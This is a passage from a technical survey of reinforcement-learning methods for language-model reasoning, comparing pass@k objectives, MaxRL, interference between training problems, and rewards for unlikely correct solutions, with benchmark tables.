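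Small differences in these results may be unreliable. For any fixed model, each extra attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before. But Llama's HumanEval score after ordinary training rises by only 0.07 points from one attempt to two, then by 1.77 points from two to four. The scores for different numbers of attempts must therefore come from separate samples or from different points in training. The gains at eight and 16 attempts are too large and consistent for such mismatches to explain them.

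Tang and colleagues' estimator uses all 16 responses as one set, so it trains for pass@16 exactly. Yet it scored 3 to 6 points lower on pass@16 than PKPO with k = 8 in all four cases, which suggests that noise matters a great deal. An entropy bonus also did worse than PKPO, even with the best of several sizes chosen for each model and task.

The effect was largest on the easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles that is hard for models of this size. Walder and Karkhanis trained until the model had gone 1,000 steps without solving a new puzzle. They report the share of training puzzles the model solved at least once during training and its scores on held-out puzzles.

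| Model | Training | Training puzzles ever solved | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | k = 1 | 12% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma2-9B | k = 4 | 82% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemma2-9B | k = 8 | 84% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 1 | 22% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 4 | 87% | 24% | 42% |
| Llama3.1-8B | k = 8 | 89% | 30% | 43% |

Here pass@k training also gave much better pass@1, because ordinary training stalled after solving a few puzzles. Walder and Karkhanis credit better exploration, but the gradient formula supports only part of that explanation. When all problems are very hard, the multiplier is close to k for every one of them, so it changes only the overall step size. The multiplier starts to matter once the model solves some puzzles, because pass@k training then stops reinforcing them while ordinary training continues. Unlike the k = 1 baseline, PKPO also doesn't penalize wrong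 responses when responses are scored only as right or wrong. The lack of a penalty could help keep the model from settling on a few kinds of answer, but the comparison doesn't separate this effect from the multiplier's.

### Pass@k training, then pass@1 training

Because PKPO works for any k, the trainer can change k partway through training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k for every larger k they tested. They report these results only as curves.

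Chen and colleagues tested the same order of training with the closed form. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. Pass@k training alone raised the model's pass@1 on Enigmata to 17.9%, compared with 12.9% for pass@1 training. It also did better on tests outside the training data, with a pass@1 of 47.7% versus 37.7% on KORBench, a reasoning test, and 7.1% versus 5.4% on the AIME 2025 exam.

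The next table shows the effect of adding a second stage of pass@1 training. The Qwen models were tested on Enigmata. Seed1.5-VL-Small, an internal ByteDance model, was tested on two sets of problems with images. Each cell lists pass@1, then pass@k.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Seed1.5-VL-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% / 10.1% | 10.9% / 21.6% | 62.9% / 76.4% |
| Pass@1 only | 12.9% / 21.3% | 45.2% / 56.0% | 63.7% / 78.9% |
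| Pass@k only | 17.9% / 29.8% | 44.5% / 57.4% | 63.0% / 80.0% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% / 40.6% | 46.8% / 57.9% | 64.4% / 80.7% |

The two-stage recipe had the best score in every column, but its gain over pass@1 training alone was large only for the 7-billion-parameter model. It added 17.9 points of pass@1 for that model, 1.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for Seed.

Much of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain comes from cryptography puzzles, on which it scored 1.2% after pass@1 training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both stages. The larger model reached 95.8% on the same puzzles with pass@1 training alone, so pass@k training may have helped the smaller model overcome a difficulty that the larger one didn't have. The smaller model also improved on the other six kinds of puzzle, where its unweighted average was 15.0% after pass@1 training and 28.9% after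 both stages.

A second stage also adds training, so the fairest comparison would be a pass@1 run as long as both stages together. Chen and colleagues' training curves suggest that such a run wouldn't close the gap, since improvement levelled off late in pass@1 training.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas in training without an answer key, which rewarded responses that agreed with the majority answer. Pass@k normally collapses in this kind of training, and Chen and colleagues' advantages only partly prevented that. The majority answer is often wrong on hard problems, so giving those problems more weight also gives more weight to false rewards. When Li and colleagues used the same advantages with true answers, response lengths stayed much more varied.

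Li and colleagues then added a self-checking step and a reward for unusual response lengths, and finished with a stage aimed at pass@1. That last stage raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average pass@1 on three benchmarks from 46.6% to 50.5%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO with true answers. This result gives some support to training for variety first and accuracy second. But most of the increase came from one benchmark, GPQA, and the first stage combined a pass@k objective with other components.

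### Changing the advantage or changing the reward

PKPO starts from an objective and derives the weights, while Chen and colleagues' later variants adjust the advantages directly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed that the two approaches are equivalent. For large groups, scaling the update on each problem by a factor that depends only on the success rate p is the same as maximizing some function F(p), which they call a surrogate reward. The gradient of F(p) is F′(p) × ∇p, so either the factor or F can be derived from the other.

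The table lists F for four training rules, with the multiplier F′(p) that each applies to the pass@1 gradient.

| Rule | F(p) | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Direct pass@4 | 1 − (1−p)⁴ | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Closed form, k = 4 | ½ arcsin √(pass@4) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

GRPO boosts nearly solved problems as much as very hard ones, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the update when most attempts succeed or most fail. Both pass@4 rules remove the boost for nearly solved problems, but the closed form does so less sharply because it still divides by the standard deviation.

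A trainer can pick any F and implement it in existing GRPO code by multiplying the advantages by F′(p)√(p(1−p)), using the group's success rate as an estimate of p. In small groups this estimate is rough, so the equivalence is only approximate.

The equivalence also helps explain a variant that Chen and colleagues call combination training. It adds the pass@k advantage, weighted by the success rate, to the GRPO advantage, weighted by the failure rate. If six of eight responses are correct and k = 4, the pass@k part is zero, and each correct response gets a quarter of its GRPO advantage of 0.58, or 0.14. In Chen and colleagues' Enigmata runs, combination training improved both pass@1 and pass@8 faster than pure pass@k training did. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that, unless k is small compared with the group, the pass@k part contributes almost nothing, and the mixture is nearly the same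 as multiplying GRPO's advantages by the failure rate. The developers of Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model, had already done something equivalent by sampling problems in proportion to their failure rate.

### Where the variety comes from

Every F in the table depends only on p, so two policies with the same success rate on every problem earn the same reward, even if one uses five approaches and the other only one. Under the closed form, as under GRPO, all correct responses to a problem also get the same advantage. Any variety therefore comes indirectly, from how much weight training gives each problem.

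Training for pass@k can help when the policy can't tell in advance which approach a problem needs. Suppose that one approach solves 60% of problems and a second solves the other 40%. Pass@1 is highest when the policy always uses the first approach, which solves 60% of problems no matter how many attempts it gets. GRPO leads to this same policy. Pass@4 is highest when the policy uses the first approach 53% of the time. It then solves 94% of problems within four attempts, although pass@1 drops to 51%. Training with the closed form would lead the policy to use the first approach about 59% of the time.

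The second approach persists here because it solves problems that the first can't. If the policy uses the first approach too often, those problems become harder for it, their multiplier rises, and training makes the second approach more likely again. If both approaches solved every problem, training wouldn't correct the imbalance, and the less common approach would persist only because training slows as problems become easy. Deliberately preserving it requires a reward that compares solutions with each other.

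The available measurements fit this account but don't test it closely. Chen and colleagues found that the share of different answers among wrong responses to maze problems stayed flat during pass@1 training and rose during pass@k training. The model's entropy also stayed higher with pass@k training on logic puzzles, and Walder and Karkhanis found higher entropy with larger k on MATH. But higher entropy can come from wording alone, and different wrong answers can come from different slips within one approach. Neither group counted the approaches used in correct solutions. Tang and colleagues' other objective, majority voting, rewards agreement on the right answer, so training on k responses jointly needn't favour variety. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, a 2026 paper, also treats pass@k as one case of a general reward for sets of responses.

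## Choosing k without losing single-attempt accuracy

Training for success in k attempts can make a model worse at single attempts. When Walder and Karkhanis trained for k = 8 on mathematics and code, pass@16 rose, but pass@1 fell by 2 to 4 points. That loss matters whenever a user sees only one response because several would take too long or no verifier is available to pick out the correct one.

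On any one problem, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by k(1−p)^(k−1), which is never negative. A small step that raises pass@k on a problem therefore can't lower pass@1 on the same problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how average pass@1 can still fall. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a step that helps with one problem can hurt on another.

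### How problems interfere

Two problems interfere negatively if a small parameter update that raises the model's success rate on one lowers it on the other. Pass@1 training weights all problems equally, so it moves the parameters in the direction that most raises the average success rate, whereas pass@k training gives hard problems more weight. If the updates that help on hard problems hurt on the rest, this extra weight can reverse the direction of the overall update.

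In this invented example, a model solves an easy problem 70% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and one shared parameter affects both. Raising the parameter by one unit adds 5 points to the success rate on the easy problem and takes 1 point off the hard one. Lowering it does the reverse. The gradient in the table is the average of the two effects, +5 and −1, after multiplying each by its weight.

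| k | Weight of easy problem | Weight of hard problem | Gradient | Effect on average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +2.00 | rises |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.80 | +0.60 | rises |
| 3 | 0.27 | 2.43 | −0.54 | falls |
| 4 | 0.11 | 2.92 | −1.19 | falls |
| 8 | 0.002 | 3.83 | −1.91 | falls |

With k = 4, training lowers the parameter. After the parameter drops by one unit, the model solves the easy problem 65% of the time and the hard one 11% of the time. Average pass@4 rises from 66.8% to 67.9%, but average pass@1 falls from 40% to 38%.

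Barakat and colleagues give a general formula for this conflict. Let J_1 and J_k be average pass@1 and pass@k, and let w_k be a problem's weight, k(1−p)^(k−1). Each problem also has an agreement score a, the inner product of its own pass@1 gradient with the gradient of J_1. The score is positive if improving on that problem also improves the average. Then

∇J_k · ∇J_1 = E[w_k] × ‖∇J_1‖² + cov(w_k, a)

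where the expectation and covariance run over problems. If the result is negative, a small step that raises pass@k lowers pass@1. The first term can't be negative, so a conflict requires a covariance negative enough to outweigh it. This happens when the problems with the largest weights have the lowest agreement scores. In the example with k = 4, the agreement scores are 10 and −2, the first term is 6.05 and the covariance is −8.42, for a total of −2.38.

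If no problem has a negative agreement score, improving pass@k doesn't conflict with improving pass@1 at any k. Pass@k training can then raise pass@1 too, as it did on Chen and colleagues' logic puzzles. Training with the same k can therefore raise pass@1 on one training set and lower it on another, even if both start with the same average pass@1.

A larger k makes conflict more likely when the harmful problems are also the hardest. In the example, the hard problem's weight is 3^(k−1) times the easy problem's, so the ratio is 3 at k = 2, 27 at k = 4 and 2,187 at k = 8. The direction reverses once the ratio exceeds 5, when k passes 1 + log 5 / log 3, or about 2.5.

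Barakat and colleagues prove a threshold of the same form for whole training sets, and it falls as the share of harmful problems grows. They assume that the model does worse on every strongly harmful problem than on any other problem, but acknowledge that this may not hold. Without that assumption, the covariance formula is still exact, but a large k no longer guarantees a conflict.

### Interference in trained models

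Barakat and colleagues first looked for the conflict without any training. They sampled 32 responses to each of 2,000 MATH problems from two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and calculated gradients for the final hidden layer only. They kept only very easy and very hard problems, which for the 8-billion-parameter model left 464 with success rates above 85% and 86 with success rates below 10%.

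The average agreement score was positive for both models with equal weights but negative for both with pass@k weights, even though the smaller model had 627 easy problems and only 29 hard ones.

This test makes a conflict easy to find. The weights that Barakat and colleagues report match k = 32, far above the 4 or 8 common in training. Leaving out problems of medium difficulty also exaggerates the contrast. The weights imply that each of the 86 hard problems had only one to three correct responses, so the gradients for those problems are noisy.

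On coding problems, 5.6% of HumanEval problem pairs interfered negatively for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 23.3% of pairs from 60 MBPP problems did so for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the strongest conflicts were between two problems that the model already solved most of the time. Such pairs can't explain the loss of pass@1, because pass@k training gives both problems very little weight.

In a more direct experiment, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five separate runs, each on 2,000 MATH problems, and tested it on 500 others. They updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA adapters). The last column of the table shows the cosine of the angle between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when the two conflict.

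| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.7, both well outside the 95% confidence intervals. The cosine turned negative by the first checkpoint, as the theory predicts if the conflict causes the drop in pass@1. But Barakat and colleagues report no matching run with pass@1 training, so some of the drop could come from further training of a model already tuned for mathematics. The experiment covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of k.

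The formula describes a single small step. Weights and agreement scores both change as the model learns, so a conflict at one checkpoint doesn't mean pass@1 will keep falling.

### When no attempt succeeds

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosing how well a model explores but unsuitable as a training objective, because the learning signal disappears where exploration is most needed. When the model almost never solves a problem, the pass@k multiplier is close to its maximum of k, but the model is unlikely to produce a correct response to learn from. When the model almost always succeeds, the multiplier is close to zero.

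This conclusion is about the gradient the trainer estimates from samples. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With k = 8, the exact pass@8 gradient is 7.9 times the pass@1 gradient. But 98.4% of groups of 16 responses contain no correct response, so they give no useful update whatever k is. The estimate is still right on average if the rare group with a success gets a large enough update, but in practice training may never produce such a group. Sampling 64 responses instead of 16 raises a group's chance of containing a success from 1.6% to 6.2%, while changing k has no effect on it.

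Yu adds that when finite sampling causes a rare approach to be lost, the model converges on the approach it already produces most often. The gap between pass@k and pass@1 then shrinks towards zero, and the extra samples provide less and less information for training.

These arguments show that pass@k training can't find solutions the model never samples, but pass@1 training can't either. The small multiplier on nearly solved problems can be an advantage, because it stops training from concentrating further on the approach the model already favours. Yu's claim that pass@k offers no new direction for learning is true for a single problem, but Barakat and colleagues show that it is false for an average over problems.

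Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested pass@k training on hard mathematics problems, where better exploration would matter most. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts at each problem, with up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt. With larger k, the trained model solved fewer of these problems within eight attempts and earned a lower average reward per attempt. The paper presents these results only as curves.

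Before training, the model occasionally solved some of these problems, with a pass@16 of 7.4% in a separate evaluation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6% and pass@16 to 32.9%. Pass@k training made less use of the rare successes than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

Qu and colleagues suggest that pass@k training gives wrong responses some of the credit, which narrows the gap between correct and wrong ones. This effect depends on the estimator, since PKPO gives wrong responses no credit when rewards are binary. Some estimators, such as Chen and colleagues' closed form, also produce smaller updates than GRPO. Smaller updates could therefore explain part of the decline Qu and colleagues found, unless they adjusted the learning rate for each k.

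They also found interference in the opposite direction, where adding easy problems to ordinary training made the model learn less from the hard ones. They call this ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning, and describe it as a tendency to keep improving where the model already earns rewards.

To remedy this, they give the model the opening of a human-written solution and tell it to continue from there. They use the shortest opening from which the model has succeeded at least once, and train on equal numbers of hard problems with and without these hints. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the hard training problems, tested without hints.

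| Training problems | Without hints in training | With hints in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% / 23.8% | 14.3% / 38.9% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |

Some of the decline in the middle column may reflect fewer attempts at hard problems, which made up only about a fifth of the largest mixture. But hints recovered most of the loss with the same mixture. They also raised its pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4% on HMMT 2025, a competition outside the training data. These results suggest that when a model almost never succeeds, it is better to change how it samples than to change k.

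### Combining every value of k

A trainer can also avoid choosing a single k. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximizing log p, the logarithm of the chance of success, instead of p itself. Ordinary supervised training does the same when it maximizes the log probability of a known right answer. The gradient of log p is a sum of pass@k gradients:

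∇log p = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)∇pass@2 + (1/3)∇pass@3 + …

The weights 1/k cancel the factor k in each pass@k gradient. This leaves 1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + … as the multiplier on the pass@1 gradient, which sums to 1/p. A problem the model solves 1% of the time therefore gets 100 times the weight of one it always solves.

With a limited number of samples, the trainer can estimate only part of this sum. If the sum stops at k = T, the multiplier is (1 − (1−p)^T)/p. Ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to T = 1.

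Ordinary policy-gradient training adds up the updates from the successful responses and divides by the total number of responses, N. This method, called MaxRL, divides by the number of successful responses instead. Tajwar and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of the sum up to k = N, so drawing more samples changes the objective as well as making the estimate less noisy.

The practical version also subtracts a baseline and skips groups with no success, which shortens the sum by one term. Its advantages are

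A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (mean of the group's rewards)

The only change from GRPO is dividing by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of +7 and each wrong one gets −1. If seven are correct, each correct one gets +0.14 and the wrong one gets −1.

The next table compares the multipliers on the pass@1 gradient. The GRPO column is for large groups, and the MaxRL column is for groups of 16.

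| Chance of success p | GRPO | Pass@8 | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 7.5 | 14.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 |

MaxRL gives more weight to hard problems while keeping some on easy ones, which should protect pass@1 better than training for pass@8 alone. But it can still lower pass@1. In the invented two-problem example, average pass@1 rises with groups of eight, where the gradient is +0.96, but falls with groups of 16, where it is −0.40, because the extra samples add terms for larger k that shift weight to the hard problem.

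MaxRL also treats all correct responses to the same problem alike, as GRPO does. In the handshake example, it would still favour the halved product over the running sum.

Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a plain policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other responses as each response's baseline. They trained a model with about 3 million parameters on a million mazes, using between 4 and 128 attempts per maze in training. MaxRL with 4 attempts beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128, at every pass@k they measured. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO had almost the same pass@k as pass@1.

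A second experiment, closer to repeated rounds of self-improvement, trained a 360-million-parameter model on the GSM8K training problems for up to 50 epochs. With GRPO and RLOO, pass@1 peaked after about 10 epochs. MaxRL overtook both at around 30 epochs and kept improving. Pass@k fell sharply with GRPO and RLOO, but with MaxRL it stayed above its starting level for much of the training.

Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. It also improved pass@k over both the starting model and GRPO in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect verifier, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same result.

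MaxRL doesn't always improve pass@k. When Gurung and colleagues used it on the Qwen model fine-tuned with verbalized sampling, pass@64 on hard problems from other benchmarks fell slightly. MaxRL is also designed for right-or-wrong rewards, so unlike PKPO it can't directly use partial credit.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, extends MaxRL with an adjustable number, γ, that sets how strongly training favours hard problems. With unlimited samples, the multiplier is p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 gives MaxRL. Each setting corresponds to a different mixture of pass@k objectives:

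| γ | Weight of pass@1 | Weight of pass@2 | Weight of pass@3 | Weight of pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for every γ. The estimator multiplies the average update from successful responses by a factor that depends on the number of successes. With one success in eight responses, the factor is 0.13 for γ = 0, 0.39 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 4.5 for γ = 2. Values of γ above 1 therefore make training depend heavily on single successes, which increases noise.

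Zheng suggests choosing γ by estimating the improvement in the target metric for an update of fixed length, then subtracting a penalty for noise. This rule assumes that the gradients of different problems are orthogonal, which leaves out the interference that Barakat and colleagues describe. It also accounts only for the immediate gain from a single update. If pass@1 is the target, equal weights always give the largest immediate gain, so the rule gives γ = 0. Yet in Tajwar and colleagues' GSM8K runs, MaxRL was slower at first but finished with the best pass@1. Zheng offers theory and worked curves but no training experiments.

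### A small k, a schedule or a mixture

A small k makes sense when the final system will make a fixed, small number of attempts. It limits the difference in weight between easy and hard problems, and a group of ordinary size contains many sets of k attempts to average over. It can also give much of the benefit of a larger k. On the ARC puzzles, Walder and Karkhanis's models solved almost as many training puzzles with k = 4 as with k = 8. But a safe value depends on how problems interfere with each other, and in the invented example even k = 3 is too large.

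Walder and Karkhanis had good results from starting with a larger k and later switching to k = 1, as did Chen and colleagues. Barakat and colleagues' checkpoints also support switching early. By step 250, their model had almost three quarters of its final gain in pass@8 but little more than a third of its final loss in pass@1. They didn't continue with pass@1 training, so their runs don't show whether the model could regain the lost pass@1 accuracy while keeping the pass@8 gain. A schedule also requires the trainer to decide when to switch.

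A mixture such as MaxRL does not require choosing k or a switching point, and it needs only a small change to existing GRPO code. It has the best evidence for improving both pass@1 and pass@k, so it is a reasonable default when answers are graded right or wrong and single-attempt accuracy matters. The trainer still has to choose the group size, because larger groups put more weight on hard problems.

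Whichever option the trainer chooses, average pass@1 can hide interference until the loss is large. To check for it, the trainer can sort a fixed set of held-out problems by their success rate before training, then track pass@1 separately for the easy, medium and hard ones. If it falls on easy problems while rising on hard ones, the trainer can lower k, switch to pass@1 or reduce γ. Barakat and colleagues also suggest capping the weights of hard problems or reducing the weight of those with negative agreement scores, but they haven't tested either. If the model still produces no correct responses to the hard problems, a different k won't help, and the extra computation is better used for more samples, hints or planning prompts.

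## Rewarding correct solutions that are unlikely or distinct

Training for pass@k changes how much weight each problem gets, but all correct responses to the same problem still get the same advantage. Other methods reward rarer correct responses more. They differ mainly in what they count as rare: a response the policy was unlikely to produce, an approach that few other responses in the group use, or a final answer that has seldom appeared before.

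### Rank bias in formal proof

He and colleagues proposed giving unlikely proofs larger rewards after GRPO improved their Lean prover at small sampling budgets but made it worse at the largest. Their explanation starts with a limit in GRPO, under which a response stops contributing to a batch's update once it has become a set fraction more likely, typically about 20%.

Suppose a model proves a theorem in half of its attempts. Making its correct proofs 20% more likely adds 10 points to pass@1 but nothing to pass@512, which was already almost 100%. If it instead succeeds in only one of every 512 attempts, the same increase adds only 0.04 points to pass@1 but raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%. Improving results at large sampling budgets therefore depends on reinforcing proofs that the model almost never writes.

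To see whether GRPO does this, they sorted the 32 sampled proofs for each of the first 800 training theorems by their probability under the starting model. They then measured how often training raised the probability of the correct proofs at each rank. Training most often raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely and almost never raised that of the least likely ones, a pattern they call rank bias.

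They found the result surprising because the clipped objective gives equal credit for making a rare proof or a common one 20% more likely, and that increase takes less added probability for the rare proof. The same bias appeared in a small simulated task with 128 possible actions. When they made success harder in that task, GRPO's pass@32 fell almost to chance.

### The unlikeliness reward

Their remedy lowers the reward for correct proofs that the policy already finds likely:

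r_i = R_i × (1 − β(G − rank_i)/G)

Here R_i is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, G is the group size, and β is 0.25. The rank is a response's position when the group is sorted from most to least likely. He and colleagues number the ranks from 1 to G but also give the most likely response rank 0. If ranks start at 0 in a group of 32, a correct response earns 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.99 if it is the least likely. Starting at 1 would change each reward by less than 0.01.

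GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual. If four of 32 proofs are correct, at ranks 0, 3, 10 and 31, ordinary GRPO gives each of the four an advantage of +2.65. With the unlikeliness reward, the most likely of the four gets +2.32 and the least likely gets +3.19, while wrong proofs stay at −0.38.

He et al. skip groups that were all correct or all wrong before the adjustment, and say that correctness therefore still determines the direction of each update. That is true on hard problems but not always on easy ones. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct and the wrong one is the least likely, the mean reward is 0.84. The 12 likeliest correct proofs earn less than the mean, so training makes them less likely.

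The number of unique proofs per step fell steadily in most of the runs. In the run that combined the unlikeliness reward with a second pass over each batch, it fell at first and then rose again, so this combination may help rare proofs recover.

### More passes over each batch

Extra passes also reduce the effect of rank bias. The most likely correct proofs can reach the 20% limit during the first pass and drop out of the update, so later passes act on the rarer ones. With two or three passes, training still raised the probability of likely proofs more often than that of unlikely ones, but it also made many rare proofs more probable. Four passes made training unstable.

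A second pass slowed training. Sampling and checking a batch took about 120 seconds and each pass took about 70, so the second pass made a training step about 37% longer, whereas the unlikeliness reward requires only a sort.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved with 32 attempts per theorem. Training went through the set once, so the model had not trained on a theorem before attempting it. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model.

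| Training | Passes per batch | KL penalty | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best version solved 205 more theorems than ordinary GRPO, or about 2% of the set, but it changed three settings at once. A separate run that only raised the KL penalty stopped pass@k from falling at large budgets but hardly improved on the starting model, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the best version's gain at those budgets. The unlikeliness reward and a second pass were about equally effective on their own, with a difference of 15 theorems.

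On 200 held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved pass@k at large k, up to 512, but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The pass@512 results are less certain because they come from a single set of 512 attempts per theorem.

He and colleagues also trained the best version on about 11,000 harder theorems and compared it with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek had trained from the same starting model with GRPO. On the held-out theorems, pass@128 was 88.8% for their model, 87.5% for DeepSeek's and 83.1% for the starting model. On miniF2F, a standard set of competition theorems, their model scored 50.6% and DeepSeek's scored 51.2%. The differences between the two trained models are about the size of the reported errors, and the models had different training data.

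### Treating correct and wrong responses differently

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, use the probability itself instead of its rank, and apply it in opposite directions to correct and wrong responses:

- Correct: A_i − γ_p log π(y_i)
- Wrong: A_i + γ_n log π(y_i)

Here A_i is the ordinary GRPO advantage and π(y_i) is the probability of response i under the policy that produced it. The logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as the probability falls, so unlikely correct responses get a larger bonus and unlikely wrong ones get a larger penalty. In one experiment, γ_p was 0.03 and γ_n was 0.01. With these settings, a correct response with a log probability of −10 gains 0.3, and one with −30 gains 0.9. Wrong responses with the same log probabilities lose 0.1 and 0.3.

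The theory behind the method uses a simplified problem in which the policy maximizes the adjusted reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. At the optimum, the odds between two correct responses are the original odds raised to the power 1 − γ_p/β, which has the effect of sampling at a higher temperature, but only among correct responses. Between two wrong responses, the power is 1 + γ_n/β, which has the effect of a lower temperature.

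An ordinary entropy bonus flattens the distribution over all responses, including wrong ones, which can lower accuracy because there are usually many unlikely ways to be wrong. In an invented version of the handshake problem, the policy starts with 60% on the halved product, 10% on the running sum, and 1% on each of 30 wrong responses. The reward multiplies the odds of a correct response over a wrong one by ten, and the bonus is half the size of β.

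| Rule | Halved product | Running sum | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 82% | 14% | 96% |
| Bonus for all responses | 56% | 23% | 78% |
| Bonus for correct responses only | 69% | 28% | 97% |
| Same, with a penalty a third as large for wrong ones | 70% | 29% | 99% |

Both kinds of bonus reduce the odds between the two correct approaches from 6:1 to about 2.4:1, but only the bonus for all responses lowers accuracy.

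Gai and colleagues blame diversity collapse on two biases. One is selection bias, in which unlikely correct responses often aren't sampled and so earn no reward. The other is what they call reinforcement bias, in which correct responses gain probability in proportion to what they already had. Like exact filtering, reinforcement bias leaves the odds between correct responses unchanged, so the loss of diversity in their simplified setting comes from selection bias.

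The penalty on wrong responses may also have a drawback. As written, the formula still updates the policy when every response in a group is wrong, and it penalizes the least likely failures most. On a problem the policy has never solved, this pushes the policy back towards its usual mistake.

### Results with differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues first tested differential smoothing on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised pass@k by about 4% over GRPO at every k. They then trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 26,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. Pass@1 improved by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO, and pass@64 improved by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

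They also compared both methods with the untrained model at much larger budgets. The table gives the change in pass@k, in points.

| Attempts | GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 16 | +7.5 | +7.4 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Differential smoothing was slightly behind GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts. But it stayed ahead of the untrained model even at 8,192 attempts, where GRPO had fallen behind the untrained model.

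The newer method also beat the unlikeliness reward at every k on Countdown and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its developers ran this comparison, though they did try several settings for the unlikeliness reward.

How much variety helps seems to depend on the task. Gai and colleagues estimated the average number of different correct solutions per problem for four tasks, then measured how an ordinary entropy bonus changed pass@8:

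| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The pattern makes sense, because spreading probability more widely is more likely to reach a correct solution when there are many. But the evidence for it comes from only four tasks, which also differ in other ways.

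### When a low probability reflects only the wording

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it depends on wording and length as well as approach. Suppose a policy chooses the halved product with probability 0.6 and the running sum with probability 0.1. Choosing the running sum instead of the halved product lowers the log probability by 1.8. Replacing a word with probability 0.9 by one with probability 0.5 lowers it by 0.6. Four such replacements lower it by more than the change of approach does, so a clumsy version of the halved product can receive a larger reward for being unlikely than a fluent running sum.

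Length has a similar effect. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a correct solution of 100 tokens gains 0.32 from differential smoothing with γ_p = 0.03, and one of 200 tokens gains 0.63. Unless the trainer corrects for length, the policy can increase its bonus by padding its solutions. The unlikeliness reward limits this effect because it uses only ranks and caps the reduction at 25%, but padding can still improve a response's rank.

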